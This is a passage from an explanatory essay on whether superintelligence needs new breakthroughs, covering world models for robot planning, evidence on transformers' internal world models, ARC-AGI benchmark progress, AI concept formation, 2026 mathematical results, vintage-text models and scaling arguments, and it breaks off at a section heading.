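The researchers also tested Cosmos, a model that generates video, in one of the laboratories. It never picked up and placed an object successfully, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. This supports LeCun's claim that predicting embeddings is more practical for planning. However, because Cosmos was so slow, the researchers had it consider only a tenth as many candidate actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether it failed because of poor predictions or because it considered too few actions.

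The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2-AC. For the pick-and-place tasks, they gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the robot's grip and one of it near its destination. They tried different camera positions by hand until one worked.

### Why the robots could not plan far ahead

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta, New York University and elsewhere, tested V-JEPA 2-AC without the intermediate pictures, giving it only a picture of the final state. It scored 0% with both the cup and the box. To move a cup, the arm may first have to move away from its final position, but a planner that tries to minimize the distance to the goal picture tends to reject that movement.

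The researchers added a second predictor that looks further ahead with each step. It plans a rough route to the goal, and the first predicted stop on that route becomes the original planner's target. Success rose to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, over 50 trials each. The best vision-language-action model in the comparison reached 68% and 36%, although it had about 77 times as much training data. The comparison is imperfect because that model received its goal in words rather than as a picture.

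An independent test suggests that better prediction alone would not have been enough. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners built on V-JEPA 2.1 and four other encoders. A planner that looked five steps ahead could reliably identify good actions only if the target was five to ten steps away, but the simulated tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend this range. The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away, compared with 40% for the learned model at twenty steps.

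The planner failed because it could not identify which of several short movements best started a long task. Planning all the way to the goal helped. Giving the planner nearby targets from an expert's demonstration also helped, raising success on the full tasks from 30% to 76%. LeCun's programme therefore needs a way to set intermediate goals or measure progress, as well as a model of physics. Reinforcement learning's running estimate of future reward could serve as the measure of progress.

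Other groups have improved the models in more ordinary ways. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) added a sense of touch, and its planner grasped and lifted an object in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for V-JEPA 2.1. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because the touch-based planner succeeded in 18 scenes where the other failed and failed in only two where the other succeeded. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) combined the two approaches by feeding V-JEPA 2's embeddings into a vision-language-action model, which raised success by 7.4% on LIBERO, a standard set of robot tasks. If such combinations keep working, world models may add to current methods rather than replace them.

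### What the world-model companies have produced

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs has published much less evidence than his former colleagues at Meta. By August 2026 it had produced papers on JEPA theory but no downloadable model or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeCun told the BBC in July that the company would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. FutureSearch gives a 21% chance that one of AMI's world models will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, but the low figure also reflects the need for AMI to release a system and compare it with language models in public. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models, so the company may never attempt that comparison.

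Other companies use the term "world model" for different products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) divides world models by function. A system can be excellent at showing a world but useless for choosing actions in it. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's small 2019 language model. They need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, and some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

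### Whether language models already have world models

LeCun's case would be much weaker if predicting sequences produced a world model as a by-product. Two well-known experiments tested this with small transformers, and Transformer describes the evidence as mixed.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to determine what was on each of the 64 squares from the transformer's internal values. The probe was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for an untrained transformer. When they altered the internal values so that the probe's output matched a different board, the transformer began to predict moves that were legal on that board. The transformer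 had therefore formed a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. These models also seemed excellent at first, because nearly every turn they predicted was legal. The researchers then applied a stricter test by checking whether the predictions fitted a single consistent map. If two routes bring a taxi to the same junction with the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations for both, but often it did not. The map the researchers reconstructed from the predictions contained streets that do not and could not exist. Forcing a detour at 1% of turns cut the share of valid journeys from almost 100% to about two-thirds.

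The results differ partly because the tests differ. A probe can read most squares correctly even if the model is inconsistent in rare positions, and Vafa's test was designed to find those inconsistencies. The training data also matter. Li's most accurate model learned from random legal games, which reach many unusual positions, while the taxi model learned from sensible routes. When Vafa and colleagues instead trained a transformer on random walks through the city, it handled detours much better. They found the same pattern in Othello, where a model trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not.

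A transformer can therefore form an accurate world model by predicting sequences, provided the data cover what happens when things go wrong. Human writing probably resembles the taxi routes more than the random games, because people mostly record what they chose to do. Text alone may therefore not be enough, but this supports learning from experience at least as much as it supports JEPA. Neither experiment tested a leading language model, and leading models now also train on their own attempts at tasks, including failed ones.

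### Robots and self-driving cars in late 2026

Self-driving cars are the strongest evidence that AI can already handle part of the physical world. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities without a driver. Waymo's own comparison, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. But the company also relies on billions of simulated miles, and its cars' driving system cannot apply what it has learned to other physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher.

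Robot arms are less reliable. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, a vision-language-action model given further training for the purpose completed 65% of its attempts at 16 simulated tasks. The rate rose to 77% when a world model chose among eight actions that the first model proposed. These are research systems, and companies may have better robots that they have not made public. Still, a failure rate of nearly one in four on short tasks is striking in a year when language models settled open problems in mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this kind of contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which made people so good at moving that they do not notice how hard it is.

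Robots may perform poorly because they have too little training data, so their performance alone doesn't show that AI needs a breakthrough. No collection of recorded hand movements is comparable in size to the internet. If data is the problem, Cameron's comparison with GPT-2 is encouraging, because language models later improved enormously with scale. But the hierarchical planner's good results with little data suggest that the training objective matters too. The best test would be to train JEPA and vision-language-action models on the same increasing amounts of robot data and see whether the performance gap closes.

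### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors also object to the goal of AGI and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure the system by how fast it learns something new.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but cheap computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied to LeCun that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction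 of possible tasks.

They conclude that specialised AIs will outperform general ones, so predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm is best at every possible problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share much structure, and the same language models now write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. The paper also allows that a general system might match a specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

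### Whether superintelligence needs physical skill

Goldfeder and colleagues include physical tasks in their standard and criticise Hassabis for defining AGI by cognitive tasks alone. But if superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it could arrive years before robotics is solved. Stephen Hawking did much of his best-known physics when he could barely move. A system without hands could send instructions to laboratory technicians, and it would hardly need their help in mathematics and software.

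LeCun's supporters can reply that understanding the physical world is different from moving through it, and that Hawking understood it. A chemist planning a new process has to foresee that a mixture will clog a pipe, and much of the knowledge this takes has never been written down. Transformer reports that advocates of world models see the same weakness outside physics, when AI agents have to break a goal such as "launch in a new market" into steps, and suspect that the agents need a better model of cause and effect.

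An AI probably needs a good world model more when its mistakes are harder to recover from. A programming agent has little need to predict what its code will do, because it can run the code and find out in seconds, which may be one reason agents have advanced so quickly in software. A drug trial takes years, and a government cannot fight the same war twice to compare strategies. In such cases, a planner has to predict the consequences before acting, and a gap in its world model would be much harder to work around. Skilled people also struggle to make these predictions, however, so an AI could beat them at strategy even with a poor world model, as long as theirs was worse.

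## The case that AI cannot yet form new concepts

A world model describes situations using a set of concepts, such as position, price or trust, and people have kept adding to that set. Nobody had the concept of natural selection in 1800, and modern biology depends on it. Some researchers doubt that AI built with current methods can form new concepts like this, which a superintelligence would presumably need to do.

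Skeptics make three separate claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, say that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, says that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills and requires a search over programs. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind says that a system trained on human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data, a limit known as the abstraction barrier. All three claims seemed fairly hard to dispute in 2021, when Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems almost entirely lacked the ability to form humanlike concepts.

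### Why Marcus and Cao want explicit symbols

Marcus demonstrated the problem in the 1990s with a simple task. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 copied as 1010 and 0110 as 0110 will copy 1111 as 1111, but the network output 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and training had only pushed the last digit towards 0. A symbolic program avoids this mistake because its rule, "output = *x*", holds for any *x*.

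This demonstration applies less well to language models. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so a copying routine it learns in one place generally works in others. Marcus's broader worry, that networks do well within the range of their examples and badly outside it, doesn't depend on that one design.

Cao is more concerned with invention. He told Transformer that an LLM is "a very, very dense net", whose holes shrink with more data and weights but never close. He thinks the human mind continually revises a graph of concepts, which may be how our ancestors came up with the idea of number. A trained LLM can recombine what it has stored, but its weights are fixed, so Cao wants to connect it to a symbolic procedure that can keep adding concepts after training.

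Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic rules. In the 1970s, programmers tried a purely symbolic approach. They interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the rules left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The neural network in a neurosymbolic system is supposed to supply that missing knowledge.

Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, offers one example of invention. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing. But when two Transformer journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists have published work on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so both systems may have drawn on an existing idea.

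### Chollet's theory of intelligence

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by training a system on enough data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that measure, a chess program that needed a million games to learn may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after fifty.

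Chollet thinks this efficiency comes from program search. The learner looks for a short program that explains the examples it has seen, then runs that program on new cases. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 20 basic operations, such as "rotate" and "recolour", there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. He therefore wants to use a neural network to suggest which programs to try, much as a chess player's intuition narrows down the moves to calculate.

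His tests are meant to measure this ability with puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles, often with several rules that interact. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules or the goal. It loses marks if it needs more actions than people did when they first played the game.

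| Version | People | Best AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 100%, by definition | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published the AI scores in *Results*, except for the 81.2%, which comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The human average for the first version comes from a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues, and ARC Prize measured the human average for the second. People and models did not always face the same puzzles, so small differences between their scores mean little.

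### How the scores rose

Language models that answered immediately did badly even on the first version, with GPT-4o scoring about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to the reasoning model o1, scored 76%. Chollet accepted this as real adaptation to new problems and suggested that o3 was in effect searching over programs written in ordinary language. If so, his theory correctly predicted what earlier models lacked. But this interpretation makes the theory harder to test, because almost any successful reasoning could count as such a search.

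Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. The July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and OpenAI's staff could not understand why it did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to memory, because the official software discarded the model's reasoning between requests. The score tripled when OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off.

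ARC Prize now tests models in a Standard setup, which carries forward only the notes a model writes, and a Provider Adapter setup, which also preserves its reasoning. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 in the Standard setup and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Letting the model reason longer often saved money. In the Standard setup, medium effort cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model took many more actions to finish each game. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the Standard setup and 100% with the Provider Adapter, and Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%.

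The Standard results are better for comparing companies, but the adapter results are probably the fairer comparison with people, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move.

Small and cheap systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 a puzzle. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public rankings. The system runs an open-weight model without internet access, and its ARC-AGI-2 run used four modest graphics chips for twelve hours.

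### Whether the results vindicate symbols

The leading agents do use explicit rules, but they write the rules themselves. ARC Prize's staff found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Zeng and colleagues built this procedure into software called Schema, which has a language model decide which parts of the grid are objects, write the game's mechanics as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99% this way on the public games without any change to their weights. That figure somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

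Frieder's agents similarly test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. This also lends a little support to the view that notes can replace changes to a model's weights, though the games are far shorter than a career.

Systems with no neural network do much worse but are very cheap. For *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic program that evolves short explanations of each puzzle. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 32% on the competition ranking, and they report that the pair did better than either alone. That supports Cao's preference for combining neural and symbolic methods. But according to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won the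 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, found that hand-made tools hurt its agent and credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images.

The evidence therefore refutes the strong version of the symbolic claim, that a network cannot reason about unfamiliar rules unless engineers build a symbolic component into it. The weaker version, that writing rules down and running them as code helps a great deal, still stands. Marcus said in 2025 that models that call code interpreters had vindicated the neurosymbolic approach. If he is right to count them, current methods are already neurosymbolic and this breakthrough has happened.

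Chollet was right that language models would need something besides more pretraining, and that turned out to be reasoning at the time of use. It is less clear whether today's models are intelligent in his sense. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

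Systems that start from almost nothing give a better idea of learning efficiency, and they are still well behind. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer on the puzzles alone, and it scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger model, also trained from scratch, that reached 36%.

None of the three versions of ARC-AGI is a good test of forming new concepts. The designers restricted them to basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that solvers would need no special knowledge. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A solver has to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to test what its staff call the "invention gap".

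### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner starts from the difference between a map and the territory it describes. A computer manipulates symbols, and in his view those symbols refer to the world only because an experiencing agent has connected them to it. He concludes that computation alone cannot discover a new basic concept. On his account, language models got concepts such as "force" and "causality" from people who had worked them out from experience, so a model can recombine such concepts but cannot add to them. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, treat this claim as an open hypothesis. If it is true, the rapid rise in benchmark scores may partly reflect mastery of what people already know, and progress could slow once models have to go beyond that.

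One objection is that a computer is a physical object, even though it manipulates symbols. If it has a camera and a robot arm, its circuits respond to the world whether or not anyone interprets them. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner by arguing that running a computation on real hardware does not remove the problem. It draws on the philosopher John Searle, who held that a physical process counts as computation only relative to an observer.

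Even if Searle was right about meaning, Lerchner's conclusion about discovery doesn't follow. AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, developed patterns of play that experts had no names for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted some of these patterns from the network in 2023, selected ones that were new and teachable, and taught them to grandmasters. The grandmasters then solved more of the relevant positions, so the concepts were useful to people whether or not they meant anything to AlphaZero.

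A defender of the barrier can reply that chess comes with its pieces and rules already defined, whereas a scientist has to decide what the pieces are. Some evidence counts against this reply, but only on a very small scale. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple agent that worked out from experience that its surroundings had properties it could not observe directly. Case and Danger's system can rediscover known differential equations from a few noisy measurements, although people chose which quantities to measure.

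*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a more practical version of the argument, which does not depend on experience or meaning. It accepts that models form concepts during training, but says they rarely decide for themselves when their vocabulary needs to grow. It judges a concept by how much it compresses a set of observations. A new concept is worth having if

length of the concept + length of the data described with it < length of the data without it

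Suppose a record of one falling object takes 50 bits, and the concept of constant acceleration takes 200 bits to define but shortens each record to 30. For 100 objects, the concept reduces the total from 5,000 bits to 3,200. For five objects, it would increase the total from 250 bits to 350, so a learner with that little data would do better without it.

New concepts also make searches shorter. In the puzzle language with 20 operations, suppose a solution takes ten steps and one new operation could replace six of them. The solution now takes five steps chosen from 21 operations, and the number of candidates falls from about 10 trillion to 4 million. The new operation is just a combination of old ones, so recombining known concepts is sometimes a way of inventing a new one. Critics who dismiss AI's results as "mere recombination" therefore need to say which combinations they would accept as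 new.

Zahavy, whose position paper The Decoder describes, thinks language models cannot invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He accepts that they can choose the best explanation from a list of known ones, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He also thinks a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. He hopes that physically consistent world models could provide the missing ability, which would make his missing step much the same as LeCun's.

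Even a system that overcame the barrier would have to check each new physical concept against real observations, so Genewein and colleagues think the pace of experiments could limit its progress. They also think many AGI copies working together might get around the barrier.

### Three mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a natural place to look for concepts invented by AI, because models have solved major problems there and software can check the proofs. Three of the results can be explained briefly.

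In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In an ordinary square grid, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point in a large grid also has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid until that distance equals 1 gives about 8*n* pairs. Larger grids allow numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, so the count grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that if the count is written as a power of *n*, the exponent must approach 1.

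An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 with arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model replaced the simple number system that corresponds to the square grid with much larger ones. Number theorists had known how to construct such systems since the 1960s, so the new step was applying them to this problem. The model recombined existing ideas, but from fields so distant that specialists had missed the connection for decades.

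The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, was that a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The determinant measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate undoes it. In 2026, people working with Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in July, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

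His second observation counts against the idea that AI succeeds only through speed, since something must have guided the search. But the counterexample is a list of polynomials that any mathematician in 1939 could have read, so if a new concept helped to find it, that concept is not visible in the answer.

An operator transforms the vectors in a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, the first axis is invariant under an operator that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude with an operator that has none. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built such operators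 on other infinite-dimensional spaces by the 1980s, so the general strategy was old. Mathematicians have had only days to decide whether Claude's construction contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

These examples don't establish that AI is incapable of new mathematical concepts. All three are counterexamples, which need less new theory than many proofs do. The Riemann hypothesis would be a better test, but according to Faisal, Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude, so an outsider can't easily tell which ideas came from whom. ARC Prize's team sees the year's results as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. That fits the three counterexamples, where people had supplied the question and the vocabulary.

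Recognising a new concept can also take decades. Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830 to study equations, and most mathematicians did not see how widely the idea applied until long after his death. A fair test of the 2026 proofs is whether mathematicians start using definitions from them to solve unrelated problems.

Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that outsiders cannot verify that a model's finding is new, because companies do not let them search the training data. Somebody would have noticed a published solution to a famous open problem, so this lack of access matters mainly for the ideas inside a proof, which might come from an obscure paper.

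### Models trained only on old text

One way to avoid that difficulty is to train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Genewein and colleagues use an extreme version as a thought experiment, in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

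They are probably right, but no human could have done it either. Einstein had all those concepts, and a geometry of curved spaces that others had developed. Getting from Newton's predecessors to relativity took thousands of scientists more than two centuries of work, including experiments. It would be fairer to ask whether a model can take the next step from what scientists knew at a given time. Demis Hassabis has suggested training one on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

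*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably remove it. For this test, several groups have therefore trained "vintage" models from scratch. Michael Hla built one to try to rediscover early twentieth-century physics. A version described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* has 3.3 billion weights and received extra training on pre-1900 physics texts to prepare it for reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. Hla reports that his model could not reason consistently but occasionally gave hints of the right answer, such as suggesting that light comes in definite quantities of energy.

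Those glimpses are weak evidence, because modern ideas can leak into the models. The standard version of Hla's model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he made a cleaner one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also points out that GPT-1900 was trained to follow instructions using answers that a modern language model wrote freely. The 1913 project avoided this by tying its model's training answers to historical sources. On a set of school science questions, its model did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, so it is far too weak to test Hassabis's suggestion.

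Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one of the largest vintage models, which has 13 billion weights, on text from before 1931. They showed it a few example programs in Python, a language created 60 years after the newest text in its training data, and it wrote some very short programs, most of them close variations on the examples. This is modest evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar kind of thing from its context, but not that it can invent one, since people had already created Python.

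The scarcity of old text makes a decisive experiment difficult. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as Llama 3. There is less text from before 1911, and very little from before Newton. If a vintage model fails to find relativity, it may just be a weak model, since a modern one trained on so little text would also reason badly. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data.

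AlphaZero found concepts in chess that it did not get from people, so the claim that machines can have only human-supplied concepts is false. The ARC-AGI scores, the 2026 proofs and the vintage models don't contradict the narrower claim that no AI has taken raw observations of the physical world and found a concept that changed a science. They also don't show that current methods could never do this.

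If AI cannot form new concepts, how much that matters depends on the definition of superintelligence. Very few scientists ever introduce an idea as basic as force or natural selection, so a system could outperform nearly all of them without introducing one. DeepMind's stricter standard, which compares a system with a large group of experts, would be harder to meet, because such a group might well come up with a new concept.

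## The case that current methods will suffice or will find what is missing

Today's models may lack lasting learning, a good model of the physical world and the ability to form new concepts, but current methods could still lead to superintelligence. Developers have repeatedly got past limits that looked permanent by building larger systems and adding components. Even if no single system gets far beyond human level, a very large group of copies might be superintelligent together. If an idea is missing, AI may help to find it. Superintelligence would then still need a breakthrough, but the wait for it could be short.

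### Limits that gave way to scale and new components

After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering almost 4 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. It still searched through sequences of moves, but DeepMind had added one neural network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning, so it could ignore nearly all of the possible sequences.

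Language models became fluent mainly through greater scale. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, often lost coherence within a few paragraphs. GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design but more than 100 times as many weights, and it could translate, answer questions and write passable news stories.

*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses cases like these to argue that researchers will probably overcome whatever obstacles remain. In July 2025, it singled out long-term memory and consistent planning as the weakness, as when playing the video game Pokémon. By late 2026, agents were finishing software tasks that take an expert a week.

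A list of obstacles that researchers have overcome omits those that remain. Catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989, still makes learning on the job difficult. AlphaGo needed a new design as well as faster computers, and the same web page acknowledges that superintelligence may need more such insights. The record is therefore better evidence that researchers eventually find what is missing than that current methods will suffice.

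### Running out of human text

Scaling has so far depended on human writing, and the amount of text needed to train models is growing faster than people can write. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, a limit known as the data wall. Supplies of images and video may last longer.

The obvious substitute is text written by models, but careless use of it makes later models worse. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 words of real text, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. There is a 37% chance that a 1,000-word sample from the model won't contain the word. If it doesn't, a new model trained only on that sample would never produce the word, and neither would later models trained only on the new model's output. Over several generations, more and more of the unusual material disappears.

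Developers can avoid much of this by keeping the human text and selecting the best of what the model produces. If a model solves a certain kind of problem only 2% of the time, 200 attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one correct solution. A program that can check answers picks out the correct solutions, and the next model trains on them and learns to solve such problems reliably. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, because its search found better moves than its network first suggested and the network then learned from them. Simulations and agents' own attempts at tasks also supply data, and developers can produce more of it with more computation. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues think the data wall may slow progress without stopping it.

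Economists also disagree about how much algorithmic progress reduces the need for data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis in which most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, and another whose author thinks most of what is called algorithmic progress is really better data. If the second analysis is right, developers will have to keep producing better data, though AI could help by building training environments.

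Selection works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. It helps much less with legal strategy or history, so the data wall could leave a system superhuman in some fields and ordinary in others.

### Many copies as a superintelligence

A company that has trained one human-level system can run as many copies as its computers allow. Genewein and colleagues use three trends from roughly the past decade to estimate how fast that number could grow. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these trends increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten.

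If the first AGI could run as 10,000 copies, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would allow 10 million copies after three years. After a decade, effective compute would have grown 10 billion-fold, so for every copy that can run today, more copies could run than there are people. Each copy could also run faster than a person thinks, and copies can exchange complete memories. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast copies would not amount to superintelligence.

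The spending trend is the hardest to sustain. If companies spent $500 billion in one year and increased their spending 2.5-fold each year, they would be spending about $122 trillion six years later, roughly the world's annual output. Local opposition has already led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

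Genewein and colleagues reply that the number of copies would grow even on a fixed budget, because cheaper hardware and better algorithms should cut the cost of a given AI workload by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

But algorithms might improve more slowly if companies stopped building bigger systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the cost of running copies also fell at the slower rate, effective compute would grow 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold a year.

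| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10-fold | 10 billion-fold |
| Spending stays flat | 4-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve slowly | 2.25-fold | about 3,300-fold |

Even in the last case, 10,000 copies would become 33 million. A shortage of money could delay the predicted outcome by years, but it is unlikely to refute the argument.

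A more serious problem is that copies share their weaknesses. AGI only has to match the median person on most tasks, and a million people with median ability at mathematics would not have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Adding members improves a group's judgement mainly when they make different mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for 101 copies that all make the same mistakes. Copies also can't speed up work that has to be done in order, so if a tenth of a project is work of this kind, adding copies can make the project at most ten times faster.

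Developers could reduce these problems by giving copies different training or by combining different models. The first AGI would also be far above the median in many fields, as current models already are. But Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of agents gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation, and they leave open which problems a large group could solve. The argument is strongest for work that splits into many parts whose results the group can check, such as searching for software flaws, and weaker for work that depends on one unusual insight.

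### What TasteVal measured

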